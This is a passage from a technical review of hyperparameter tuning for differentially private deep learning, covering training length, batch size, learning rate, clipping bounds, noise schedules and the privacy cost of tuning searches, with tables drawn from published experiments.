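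A search in *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) found a similar best training length with a different optimiser, which uses 500 public images to adjust each step to the curvature of the loss. With the same architecture, batch size and ε, the best run took 2,640 steps.

The decline after the peak is harder to explain. De and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every run length, so under the model accuracy should have levelled off, but it fell. The model assumes that small and large steps cross the loss surface equally well, which is only roughly true of a neural network. The experiment didn't isolate the cause.

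Other evidence points more toward a plateau in accuracy. In *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), private training at one setting of the tested method reached almost the same best accuracy in 150 iterations as in 300.

### Why larger batches need more epochs

De and colleagues then repeated the search for batch sizes from 256 to 16,384. For small batches, the best number of epochs stayed roughly constant, so doubling the batch size halved the best number of steps. For large batches, the best number of steps stopped falling and the best number of epochs rose in proportion to the batch size, which increased the computation needed. In their final CIFAR-10 settings at ε = 8, the 16-layer network trained for 202 epochs on the full 50,000 images with batches of 4,096, and the 40-layer network trained for 655 epochs with batches of 16,384.

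The best learning rate η rose in proportion to the batch size B while batches were small, then stopped rising at about the batch size where the epoch count began to climb. Doubling B doubles η and halves the number of steps T when batches are small, and changes neither when they are large, so ηT stays about the same throughout, as the model predicts. The learning rate probably stops rising because it reaches the largest value the loss surface allows. Beyond that point, training still needs a minimum number of steps, so larger batches mean more epochs.

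Accuracy kept improving as batches got larger, even though the batch size B cancels out of the formula for accumulated noise. That formula assumes that σ is large, which isn't true for small batches. With batches of 256, 100 epochs and ε = 8, the simpler formula gives σ ≈ 0.45, whereas the fuller one gives about 0.75, so the run accumulates about two-thirds more noise than the simpler formula implies. De and colleagues recommend a batch size of around 2,048 on this dataset when computing power is limited.

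### ImageNet at a fixed ε

Kurakin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 10 to 90 epochs at three fixed values of ε, with δ = 10⁻⁶. They raised σ for the longer runs to keep ε the same and tuned the learning rate each time.

| Epochs | ε = 4.57 | ε = 71.5 | ε ≈ 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 10.5% | 46.0% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 14.5% | 48.6% |
| 50 | 6.7% | 15.8% | 48.7% |
| 70 | 7.2% | 17.0% | 48.2% |
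| 90 | 7.6% | 17.8% | 48.3% |

The paper concludes that accuracy reaches its limit somewhere between 40 and 70 epochs. This is true only of the last column, where ε is so large that it gives no privacy protection. In the other two columns, accuracy was still rising at 90 epochs, although more slowly. At ε = 4.57, it rose 3.1 points between 10 and 50 epochs and 0.9 points between 50 and 90.

These runs were probably much shorter than the length at which accuracy would peak, if it peaks at all. With batches of 1,024, their usual size, ten epochs at ε ≈ 4.6 required σ = 0.56. The formula for μ is only a rough guide at such low noise, but it gives σ of about 0.9 for a run nine times as long with the same privacy. That is 1.6 times as much noise per step, compared with three times as much under the √T law. Because the increase is relatively small, it is unsurprising that longer training helped.

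Kurakin and colleagues' runs at ε = 10 also improved with length. Training from scratch with batches of 4,096 gave 12.0% accuracy after 10 epochs, 19.0% after 40 and 20.6% after 70. A network pretrained on public photographs of places, then partly fine-tuned on ImageNet with batches of 65,536, reached 33.0%, 44.9% and 47.9% after the same numbers of epochs. With batches of about a million images, accuracy reached only 18.4% after 70 epochs. Those 70 epochs contain only about 85 steps, and they suspected that the run was too short for such a large batch.

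Another of their experiments goes up to 640 epochs, but it can't show whether longer training helps at a fixed ε, because σ depended only on the batch size and each extra epoch raised ε. With batches of about a million, going from 10 epochs to 640 raised accuracy from 0.14% to 6.2% and ε from 5.6 to 72. In the fixed-ε runs, training for 90 epochs reached 17.8% at nearly the same ε as the 640-epoch run, but the learning rate was tuned for each of those runs and not for the 640-epoch experiment.

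Later runs on large datasets were much longer. De and colleagues trained a 50-layer network from scratch on ImageNet for 71,589 steps (about 920 epochs) at ε = 8. They chose that length to fit their computing budget, so the run gives little evidence of where accuracy peaks.

In one fine-tuning experiment, researchers took a 200-layer network pretrained on Google's internal collections of labelled images and trained only its final layer on ImageNet. At ε = 8, this took 4,000 steps with batches of 262,144, or roughly 800 epochs, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. This was practical because the frozen layers always give the same output for the same image, so the researchers could compute those outputs once and store them.

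The gap was even larger on Places-365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of scenes, where fine-tuning the last layer took about 3,100 epochs with privacy and 26 without. The private run used σ = 2, the best of the three noise levels tried (1, 2 and 3), so the longest run did not give the best result.

Practitioners often hear that more epochs help private training until accuracy saturates. This advice is compatible with accuracy peaking and then falling, because ordinary schedules, such as 90 epochs on ImageNet, are usually far shorter than the best private length. Lengthening such a run while raising σ will then improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096, more epochs stop helping at a little over 200.

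### How the best length changes with ε

While tuning on CIFAR-10, De and colleagues noticed that the best number of steps grew roughly linearly with ε when other settings stayed the same. To reduce tuning on ImageNet, they used this rule to set the number of steps, halving it each time they halved ε, from 4,000 at ε = 8 to 250 at ε = 0.5. The ImageNet step counts are therefore not evidence for the rule.

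The CIFAR-10 settings that they tuned separately for each ε show a different pattern, as do the 2026 searches, which add SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and UTKFace (photographs of faces). The last two columns compare ε = 8 with ε = 1.

| Experiment | Steps at ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Growth in T | Growth in ηT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 875 | 1,125 | 1,687 | 2,468 | 2.8× | 5.6× |
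| De and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 40 layers | 906 | 1,156 | 1,765 | 2,000 | 2.2× | 4.4× |
| Natural gradient, CIFAR-10 | 840 | 1,320 | 1,920 | 2,640 | 3.1× | 6.3× |
| Natural gradient, SVHN | 1,360 | 1,870 | 2,040 | 3,400 | 2.5× | 5.0× |
| Natural gradient, UTKFace | 550 | 850 | 900 | 1,700 | 3.1× | 6.2× |

An eightfold increase in ε raised the best number of steps only two to three times, which is closer to square-root growth than to linear growth. But the best learning rate also doubled in every row, so their product, ηT, grew four to six times.

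Panda and colleagues give a linear rule for choosing ηT, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, as ε changes. They point out that a looser privacy budget allows more steps at the same noise, less noise and a higher learning rate over the same number of steps, or some of each. Their method finds the best ηT in trial runs at small values of ε, such as 0.1 and 0.2, then fits a straight line to the results and extends it to the target ε. The line can start above zero, so ηT doesn't have to double when ε does.

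The noise model may explain why the rule is roughly linear. Accumulated noise is about ηCT/(μN), so if a network can tolerate a certain amount of noise, the largest ηT it can tolerate is proportional to μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, raising ε from 1 to 8 raises μ from about 0.27 to 1.67, a factor of 6.2, which is near the top of the range in the last column.

The published settings allow a more direct check, because De and colleagues list every number in ησC√T/B. For their CIFAR-10 networks, this quantity is between 0.08 and 0.15 per weight at every ε from 1 to 8. Their reported learning rates differ by factors of two, so a much narrower range would be surprising.

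Their best ImageNet classifier was built on a different pre-trained network, and its accumulated noise again stayed within a factor of two, between about 0.055 and 0.11. They trained it for 1,000 steps at every ε from 0.5 to 8 and raised the learning rate from 10 to 100 as ε increased. These are only a few image experiments from one group, but they suggest that accumulated noise is a more stable target than the number of epochs.

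The best training configuration can still depend on the privacy budget ε, as *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) also found for language models.

### Why stopping early doesn't recover the noise

The curves above compare separate runs, each with σ chosen for its length, so stopping a long run early doesn't give the accuracy of a shorter run.

The 10,000-step CIFAR-10 run from the worked example needs σ = 5.9 to stay within ε ≈ 7.4. If its accuracy stops improving after 2,500 steps, the trainer can stop there, but those steps were trained with the noise set for 10,000. A run planned for 2,500 steps would have used σ = 3.0, about half as much, for the same ε. The stopped run has a stronger privacy guarantee, with μ ≈ 0.78 and ε ≈ 3.3, but its accuracy is that of a network trained at ε ≈ 3.3.

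Stopping can still be worthwhile if accuracy has begun to fall, because it prevents further loss. The remaining privacy budget would also allow another 2,500 steps at σ ≈ 3.4, and their less noisy gradients could recover some of the lost accuracy.

Stopping early also raises a reporting problem. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of private chest X-ray classifiers, the software calculated the privacy loss after every epoch and ended training just below the limit, at ε = 0.99 for a limit of 1. The ε reported for each run covers only the epochs up to the one at which the model had converged. If private records influence the choice of that epoch, the choice can leak information, and the smaller ε isn't a guarantee fixed in advance. The limit for the whole run is safer to report, and the study's runs stay under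 it.

### Varying the noise during a run

σ can change during a run. *Dyn-D²P* (2025), a method for training across several computers without a central server, gives each step a larger share of the privacy budget than the last, so the noise shrinks exponentially as training proceeds. The valley picture gives a reason to do this, since no later steps can reduce the effect of noise added at the end.

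Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to spend privacy*, worked out when such a schedule is best. If step t uses ρₜ of a fixed total budget, its noise variance is proportional to 1/ρₜ. The damage to the final weights is aₜ/ρₜ, where aₜ measures how strongly noise added at step t still affects the end of the run. Moving a little budget from a step with a smaller aₜ/ρₜ² to one with a larger value reduces the total damage. The best schedule therefore makes aₜ/ρₜ² equal at every step, so ρₜ is proportional to √aₜ.

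This rule can favor early or late steps, depending on whether noise fades or grows during training. In a simple valley, early noise fades, so late steps should get more of the privacy budget. On a surface that pushes nearby weights apart, early noise grows, so early steps should get more. If only the learning rate changes during the run, aₜ is proportional to η², and each step's budget should be proportional to its learning rate.

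Biccari and Song found small gains in most of their experiments, which measured how far the final weights lay from those of a noiseless run. With a constant learning rate, the optimised schedule reduced the squared distance by 1% to 2% on a tabular task and by less than 0.02% on a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. When they trained only a small classifier on top of frozen features, the optimised schedule gained 4% to 8% over spending the privacy budget evenly, and the schedules they plotted favoured early steps.

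The large gain came in runs where the learning rate increased partway through. Using more of the privacy budget after that point cut the squared distance by about 27%. At the strictest budget, test accuracy rose from 68.61% to 69.43%, which closed about a third of the gap to training without noise. Allocating the budget in proportion to the learning rate worked just as well.

Their accounting also leaves out the extra privacy from random sampling. Under Poisson sampling, steps with σ below 1 use much more of the privacy budget, so uneven schedules would probably gain even less in the small-batch runs where σ is already low.

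*StraightDP* (2026) tested uneven noise on image generators. It divides the training steps into groups, each of which trains a different stage of turning random noise into a picture. A planner chose each group's clipping bound and noise multiplier using public data. The improvement over uniform noise was no larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

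## Choosing batch size, learning rate and clipping bound together

Once ε, δ and the dataset size are fixed, the batch size B and the number of steps T determine the noise multiplier σ. The learning rate η and the clipping bound C determine how much that noise harms training, so the best values of B, T, η and C depend on one another.

Published advice on batch size looks contradictory, and much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment held constant. De and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising up to the largest batches they tried. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, concluded that batch size has little influence, and Rehn and colleagues often got their best results from moderate batches. A larger batch means more epochs and more computation if the number of steps is fixed, but fewer steps if the number of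 epochs is fixed.

### Batch size at a fixed number of steps

In units of C, the noise in the averaged gradient is σ/B. Doubling B also doubles the sampling rate q, so σ has to rise to keep the same privacy guarantee, and the noise falls by less than half. How much σ rises depends on how large it already is. The table applies the formula for μ to the earlier worked example (N = 45,000, μ = 1.56, ε ≈ 7.4) with the run fixed at 2,500 steps.

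| Batch size B | Epochs | σ needed | σ/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14 | 0.54 | 0.0021 |
| 1,024 | 57 | 0.97 | 0.00095 |
| 4,096 | 228 | 3.0 | 0.00073 |
| 16,384 | 910 | 11.7 | 0.00071 |

Increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 examples removes about two-thirds of the noise in each step. Increasing it again to 16,384 removes another 3% and takes four times as much computing. The formula underestimates ε in the low-noise rows. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) lists one run for which the formula gives ε ≈ 5.5 and a numerical accountant gives 7.0. The true σ for small batches is therefore higher than the table shows, and moving to larger batches helps more.

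Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved in *Subsampling is not Magic* that the levelling-off is general. They split the variance of the private gradient into a part from sampling a random batch and a part from the added noise. The noise part is proportional to (σ/q)². As the number of steps grows, the σ that the privacy budget requires becomes proportional to q, so the noise part stops depending on the batch size. The sampling part keeps shrinking as batches grow. They conclude that large batches always help, a lot when σ is small and only by reducing the sampling part when σ is large.

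For a deep network, though, the sampling variance is tiny. An average of 4,096 clipped gradients has a sampling variance of at most C²/4,096, summed over all the weights. With σ = 3 and 2.7 million weights, the added noise has a total variance of about 1.4C², some 6,000 times as much. Sampling variance lies in the directions that the gradients take, so it may matter more than its size suggests. Still, large batches help in practice mostly by moving a run out of the region where σ is below about 2, and increasing the batch size further brings little gain.

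Experiments at a fixed number of steps are consistent with this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn table entries into sentences and found that larger batches almost always did better when the other settings stayed the same. The signal-to-noise ratio in the first 30 steps rose with batch size up to a threshold and correlated with the quality of the final model. De and colleagues retuned σ and η for every batch size, which in effect lets the number of epochs grow. With a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised validation accuracy from 66.3% to 70.0%.

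### Batch size at a fixed number of epochs

Computation depends mainly on the number of examples processed, so a limited compute budget fixes the number of epochs. The next table keeps the example at 228 epochs.

| Batch size B | Steps T | σ needed | σ/B | σ√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40,000 | 0.97 | 0.0038 | 194 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 161 |
| 4,096 | 2,500 | 3.0 | 0.00073 | 150 |
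| 16,384 | 625 | 5.9 | 0.00036 | 147 |

Now σ/B keeps falling as the batch grows. Quadrupling the batch at least halves the noise in each step, but it also cuts the number of steps to a quarter. The last column, which Rehn and colleagues call cumulative noise, changes much less.

Tramèr and Boneh explained why the two effects can cancel. They observed numerically that, at a fixed number of epochs, σ grows in proportion to √(B/N). Suppose one run takes k steps with batch size B, learning rate η and noise σ, and another takes a single step with batch size kB, learning rate kη and noise √k·σ. The total noise added to the weights has variance kη²σ²C²/B² in both cases. If the gradients hardly change during those k steps, the signal is the same too. So the batch size should not matter if the learning rate rises in proportion to it.

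They tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. They picked the best learning rate for batches of 512 and scaled it up linearly for 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The learning curves were nearly identical. They advised fixing the batch size and tuning only the learning rate, as one would without privacy. Linear scaling also explains an older recommendation by Abadi and colleagues, who found that a batch of about √N examples works best but varied the batch size while keeping σ and η fixed, so the learning rate suited only some of the batch sizes.

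The cancellation fails at both ends of the batch-size range. For small batches, σ is higher than the square-root rule predicts, so the run in the table accumulates about 30% more noise at B = 256 than at 4,096. Li and colleagues put the failure at sampling rates below about 1/256, which is a batch of roughly 200 on a dataset of 50,000. Ordinary fine-tuning of language models uses sampling rates in this range. When they swept batch size and learning rate together at ε = 3 and a fixed number of epochs, the best GPT-2 models scored about 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, and needed both a large batch and a large learning rate. The small values customary without privacy did considerably worse, although linear scaling predicts equal scores.

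With very large batches, the learning rate can't rise any further and the run has too few steps. Tramèr and Boneh saw this in their search, where overly large batches hurt networks trained from raw pixels.

Between these limits, batch size makes little difference at a fixed number of epochs, and Panda and colleagues also found that it has only a small effect under their rule for ηT. Rehn and colleagues showed how the limits change with the privacy budget.

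### Cumulative noise and the minimum number of steps

If η rises in proportion to B, η/B is constant and the noise that builds up in the weights is proportional to σ√T. So, at least for plain DP-SGD, σ√T is the right quantity to compare across batch sizes at a fixed number of epochs. Ponomareva and colleagues recommended plotting σ/B against B and choosing the batch size where the curve flattens. This works at a fixed number of steps, but at a fixed number of epochs the curve never flattens. The method then always selects the full dataset as one batch, which Rehn and colleagues found to be a poor choice.

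Their rule is to take the smallest batch whose cumulative noise, σ√T, is close to the minimum, as long as the run still has enough steps. At the same cumulative noise, a smaller batch is better because each gradient reflects more recent weights. A run on CIFAR-100 needs at least about 20 steps, so an eight-epoch run on its 50,000 images can't use batches larger than about 20,000.

Stricter budgets allow smaller batches. By the formula for μ, over eight epochs at ε = 0.5, batches of 256 add about 11% more cumulative noise than full-batch training. At ε = 8, they add roughly four times as much as full-batch training, because σ has fallen to about 0.5. The flat region therefore narrows as ε grows, and the best batch size in their experiments rose with ε. It also rose with the number of epochs, most steeply when there were few. This runs against the common intuition that a stricter budget calls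 for a larger batch, though the intuition does hold at a fixed number of steps if σ would otherwise be low.

The argument that links σ√T to the noise in the weights applies to plain SGD and does not carry over directly to DP-Adam, which Rehn and colleagues mostly used. DP-Adam is a private version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. With DP-Adam, their best learning rate often grew like √B rather than B, but cumulative noise still distinguished good batch sizes from bad ones.

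### Searching with small batches

Tuning with batches of 16,384 takes a lot of compute. According to *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022), a single ImageNet run at that batch size takes four days on 32 high-end GPUs. Their method cuts the search to less than a day on one GPU, and relies on a quantity they call the total amount of noise (TAN).

TAN compares how far the noise pushes the weights over a whole run with how far one example can push them. In each step, the example enters the batch with probability q = B/N and contributes at most C/B to the average, so its expected contribution over T steps is at most TC/N. The noise in the averages adds up to σC√T/B. Dividing the example's contribution by the noise gives q√T/σ, which is the inverse of TAN up to a constant factor and matches μ when σ is large. Sander and colleagues found that ε depends on TAN alone as long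 as σ is above about 2. Below 2, ε rises quickly at the same TAN, and below 0.5 no meaningful privacy remains.

If the noise multiplier σ is below 2, doubling both σ and the batch size B leaves the noise in each step unchanged and greatly lowers ε. If σ is above 4, halving both barely changes ε and halves the computation. Many of the best published runs therefore have σ between 2 and 4.

The noise multiplier σ affects training only through the ratio σ/B. For their hyperparameter search, Sander and colleagues therefore replaced B = 16,384 and σ = 2.5 with B = 128 and σ ≈ 0.02 and kept the number of steps. This leaves the noise in each averaged gradient unchanged and takes 1/128 of the computation. The trial runs have practically no privacy guarantee and serve only to find good settings for one full-size private run.

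The search covered learning rates, momentum, weight averaging and data augmentation. The same settings gave the highest accuracy at batch sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, improving on the starting configuration, taken from De and colleagues, by 5.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The gain in the full-size run was 6.7 points. A separate test on CIFAR-10 compared two orderings of the layers inside a network, and the same ordering did better at an eighth of the batch size as in the full-size runs.

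They also used the trials to choose the number of steps. Holding σ at 2.5, they cut T to a quarter and doubled B, which keeps TAN constant, and raised η in inverse proportion to T. This shortened the run from about 920 epochs to about 460. In the trials, accuracy was 1.3 points higher with 18,000 steps than with 72,000, but 6.2 points lower with 9,000 steps and 1.9 points lower with 288,000. The shorter schedule also did better at full size, where it raised accuracy from 36.1% to 39.2%, more than twice the gain in the trials.

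The method has a more puzzling weakness on ImageNet. At constant σ/B and constant T, accuracy should not depend on the batch size, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly did, but on ImageNet it fell steadily with every doubling of the batch. Small trials therefore overstate the accuracy of the private run, and forecasting it requires fitting a line to trials at several batch sizes. Sander and colleagues suggest that the natural randomness of small batches helps training, as it often does without privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the effect, because for a network with about 25 million weights at this noise level, sampling contributes at most about 1% of the total variance even at B = 128. The work on scaling laws for private language models had a similar result, which Rehn and colleagues describe as a surprising finding that smaller physical batches sometimes did better at high noise.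 Both results conflict with the argument of Räisä and colleagues that less sampling variance is always an advantage, and neither has an accepted explanation.

In practice, trials without privacy may be impossible on sensitive data. Sander and colleagues say their transfer method can't be used in that case, and propose searching on a similar public dataset instead. That assumes the best settings carry over to the sensitive dataset.

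*Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (2023) keeps the trials private and reduces the compute they need. It tunes on a random subset of m of the n examples, with the same q, σ, C and number of steps as the final run, so ε is the same for both. It then multiplies the best learning rate from the subset by n/m. Because q is constant, the batch also grows by n/m, so this is linear scaling again. However, the average gradient is noisier in the trials than in the final run, and Rehn and colleagues' findings on clipping suggest that the best C can be different in a harder trial.

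### What the clipping bound does

A small C causes a distortion known as clipping bias, because clipping shortens long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged. Suppose a batch has 90 examples with gradients of length 1 pointing east and ten with gradients of length 20 pointing north. The true sum is 90 east and 200 north. With C = 1, the clipped sum is 90 east and 10 north, almost at right angles to the direction that would help the ten hard examples. With C = 10, it is 90 east and 100 north, which is much closer to the true sum, but the noise is ten times as large.

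In the standard form of DP-SGD, C also changes the size of every step, so a change in C requires a change in η. De and colleagues remove this link by dividing the clipped gradients and the noise by C:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1/C, 1/‖gᵢ‖) + σ·ξ ]

Dividing the clipped gradients and the noise by C gives the same algorithm, with a factor of C absorbed into the learning rate, and does not change the privacy guarantee. Gradients longer than C now have length 1, and shorter ones have length ‖gᵢ‖/C. The noise no longer depends on C. Raising C makes easy examples, those with short gradients, count for less.

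In this form, once C is smaller than every gradient norm in the batch, lowering it further changes nothing, because every clipped gradient already has length 1. That explains why several groups found that a wide range of small C values worked equally well after rescaling η. Li and colleagues got their best language models with C = 0.1, small enough to clip nearly every gradient throughout training. De and colleagues and Sander and colleagues both used C = 1 everywhere, as do recent papers such as *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), which presents an optimiser that needs no tuning of C.

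Adaptive optimisers also obscure the link between the learning rate and the clipping bound C. Adam, for example, divides by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor such as C largely cancels. *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2022) identifies an intrinsic connection between the two settings, and finds that DP-Adam has a significant advantage when the privacy budget must also cover the hyperparameter search.

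Raising the multiplier in LoRA fine-tuning can also act much like raising the learning rate. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small added correction, which the multiplier scales. For private fine-tuning of language models, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) raises the multiplier from 32 to 512 and leaves the learning rate at its ordinary value. The stated reason is that this amplifies the trained weights without adding noise to the gradients. However, it also amplifies the noise already in those weights by the same factor.

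### A formula for the best clipping bound

Rehn and colleagues derived the C that minimises the expected squared error between the noisy clipped gradient and the true one, for a given batch in the standard form. The error has two parts:

error(C) = C²σ²d + ‖ Σ (‖gᵢ‖ − C)/‖gᵢ‖ · gᵢ ‖²

Here d is the number of trained weights, and the sum runs over the examples whose gradients are longer than C. The first term is the noise and the second is the part of the gradient that clipping removes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

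C* = N·G / (N·N + σ²d)

where G is the sum of the gradients that get clipped and N is the sum of their directions, each with length 1. (The best C can also coincide with the length of one of the gradients, where the error has a kink.) If all m clipped gradients pointed the same way, the formula would reduce to their average length times m²/(m² + σ²d). So C* is the average length of the long gradients, scaled down by a factor that depends on the noise.

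For m = 4,096 and d = 2.7 million, the factor is 0.41 at σ = 3 and 0.15 at σ = 6. If the gradients stay the same, a stricter privacy budget calls for a smaller C, as earlier theory predicted.

Rehn and colleagues observed the opposite in most of their experiments. Their explanation is that a network trained with more noise learns less, so more examples remain hard and keep long gradients, which raises the average length in the formula. They measured gradient lengths throughout training and found that the lengths shifted upwards as ε fell.

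The formula also shows why the effect of longer gradients can dominate. Rehn and colleagues mostly trained only the classifier and the scale and shift of the normalisation layers, at most 1.5% of the weights, or about 75,000 of the roughly 5 million in their smaller model. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, with batches of 4,096 and eight epochs at ε = 0.5, σ is about 4.4 and σ²d about 1.4 million, while m² could be as high as about 17 million. The gradients of different classes don't line up, so the true gap is smaller, but noise still affects C* only weakly here. If all 5 million weights are trained, σ²d rises to about 100 million and noise affects C* strongly. In that case Rehn and colleagues found that the best C was slightly smaller with more noise.

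Nobody can use the formula to set C in advance, because G and N come from the private gradients and releasing them would use up privacy budget. C* also minimises the error of only one step. Rehn and colleagues connect that error to training progress only through an upper bound on how much a step reduces the loss, so C* may not give the best final accuracy.

### How much tuning C gains

The experiments used two image models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to ImageNet. ViT-Tiny has about 5 million weights and ViT-Base about 85 million. The main datasets were CIFAR-100, SUN397 (87,002 images in 397 classes of uneven size) and Cassava (about 6,000 photographs of cassava plants in five disease classes, also of uneven size). For each combination of model, dataset and ε, Rehn and colleagues searched a full grid of batch sizes, about eight learning rates and a range of clipping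 bounds, which went up to 42 on SUN397 and Cassava. They reported macro accuracy, which averages over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

On SUN397, the best clipping bound C was larger at strict privacy budgets than at loose ones, and larger for ViT-Tiny than for ViT-Base at ε = 0.25. Rehn and colleagues attribute both results to difficulty. In their account, strict privacy, a weaker pre-trained model, a harder dataset or too little compute all leave more examples with large gradients, and all favour a larger C.

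To see which classes benefit, they measured the retained weight of each class, meaning the average of min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) over its examples. In the easy setting, the classes kept similar shares of their gradients at every C. In the hard one, a small C removed most of the gradient from the classes the model was already worst at, and a larger C raised accuracy on those classes while slightly lowering it on the easy ones. They saw the same pattern with plain DP-SGD, with LoRA, on text, and in a small network trained from scratch, though the differences in accuracy were small on text.

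Zhiqi Bu and coauthors introduced automatic clipping in 2023 to remove the need to set the clipping bound C. The method scales every gradient to about the same length, which amounts to using an extremely small C. Rehn and colleagues compared it with standard clipping on ViT-Tiny, tuning batch size and learning rate for both methods and using three random seeds.

| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned C |
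|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| SUN397 | 1 | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Cassava | 1 | 69.9% | 70.9% |
| Cassava | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The gain is about three points when the task is hard and the classes are uneven, but almost nothing on CIFAR-100 or on Cassava at ε = 8. Even on Cassava at ε = 1, the two methods' results overlap across seeds. For a balanced dataset with a strong pre-trained model, fixing C at a small value loses little accuracy. On medical data, where the rare class is often the one that matters, C is worth tuning. Overall accuracy would hide the loss from a poorly chosen C because it gives rare classes so little weight.

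Ponomareva and colleagues suggested training without noise to find the smallest clipping threshold C that does only slight harm, then using it in the private run. Rehn and colleagues argue that this works only when the noise leaves the gradients roughly unchanged, because the long gradients that noise produces don't appear in a search without noise.

Results still conflict on which clipping bound works best when all of a model's weights are fine-tuned. Rehn and colleagues found that very large bounds, around 40 to 75, worked best for their image models on both easy and hard tasks, because gradients over many more weights are longer. Li and colleagues found that a small bound worked best for GPT-2. The tasks, models and learning-rate grids differ too much to say which difference is responsible.

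### An order for tuning

Several of these choices can be made with a privacy accountant alone, without training, so they come first. The order matters more than in ordinary training because every trial on private data uses some of the privacy budget.

1. Decide how many epochs the available computing allows, and which layers to train. Fewer trained weights mean less total noise. In one sweep by Rehn and colleagues on SUN397 at ε = 0.5, the smallest LoRA correction reached 41.1% and one 16 times as large reached 38.0%. At ε = 8 they were about equal.
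2. Choose the batch size with the accountant. If epochs are limited, compute σ√T for a range of batch sizes and take the smallest batch within a few per cent of the minimum, then check that enough steps remain. If computing is plentiful, fix the number of steps and raise B until σ/B flattens, which usually happens once σ is between 2 and 4.
3. Write the update in the form divided by C, start from C = 1, and search the learning rate over a wide range of evenly spaced multiples. The learning rate has the largest effect, and Rehn and colleagues warn that a poor one masks the influence of everything else.
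4. Search C together with the learning rate, in steps of about ten. Go upwards if ε is below about 1, the classes are uneven or the pre-trained model is weak, and judge the result by accuracy per class.
5. Vary the number of steps last, and change η in inverse proportion so that ηT stays near its best value. A large change in T calls for another look at the batch size.

Most of steps 3 to 5 can be done on public data that resemble the private data, using small-batch trials like those Sander and colleagues ran. Rehn and colleagues recommend searching over B, C and η jointly for each task, which is safer than tuning them one at a time but needs hundreds of runs.

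Researchers can predict some of these relationships. An accountant gives σ for any B and T, and linear scaling of η works over a middle range of batch sizes. For language models, *VaultGemma* (2025) predicts the best learning rate from the size of the model and the noise-to-batch ratio. For each of many configurations, it trained seven models with different learning rates, fitted a parabola to their final losses and took the parabola's lowest point as the best rate.

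No comparable rule exists for the minimum number of steps. No one can predict the batch size at which the learning rate will stop rising, or how much accuracy ImageNet training will lose as batches grow at constant noise. The best clipping norm C depends on how hard the private examples are for a network already hindered by noise, which so far can only be learned by training it. Panda and colleagues called the choice of settings an open problem in private deep learning in 2024, and it remains open for these interactions.

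## The privacy cost of tuning and the reliability of reported gains

Every ε given so far covers a single training run. Finding good settings takes many runs, and each run on private data can leak more of it. Most published values of ε cover only the final run. Many published gains are also no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

### Why the best of many runs leaks more than one

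Tuning hyperparameters without privacy can leak information about individual records, even if it is followed by a single private training run. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, tuned a small classifier's one hyperparameter on 40 synthetic points without noise. Adding eight outliers changed the best value, so anyone who saw that value could infer that the outliers were in the data.

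Training each trial privately limits the leak, but choosing the best one still increases it. Suppose a training run fails 1% of the time without a particular record and 2.7% of the time with it, about the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. If the trainer always does ten runs and publishes the best, a failed model is published only if all ten fail. Each run multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so this outcome is about 22,000 times as likely with the record, which corresponds to ε = 10. Papernot and Steinke show that, in the worst case, the privacy loss from a fixed number of runs can reach the sum of the losses from the individual runs.

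An outcome this rare fits within any ordinary δ, so the real privacy loss is lower. A trainer can add up the privacy losses of the search as if every run were published. By simple addition, ten runs at ε = 8 would total ε = 80. In terms of μ, the total grows only with the square root of the number of runs, so ten runs at μ = 1.67 total μ = 5.3, or ε ≈ 36. A hundred runs total ε ≈ 210.

### Running a random number of trials

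Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar found in 2019 that tuning uses much less of the privacy budget if the number of runs is random. Papernot and Steinke extended their method to DP-SGD. The trainer draws a number K from a chosen distribution, trains K private models, each with settings picked at random from the candidates, and releases only the best model and its settings. Scoring the models uses more of the budget if it is done on the training data instead of separate held-out data.

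Randomizing the number of runs, K, helps because some searches are short. If K follows a geometric distribution with a mean of ten, one search in ten has only one run. In the example above, nearly every failed model released comes from such a search, and the record makes releasing a failed model only about 2.8 times as likely.

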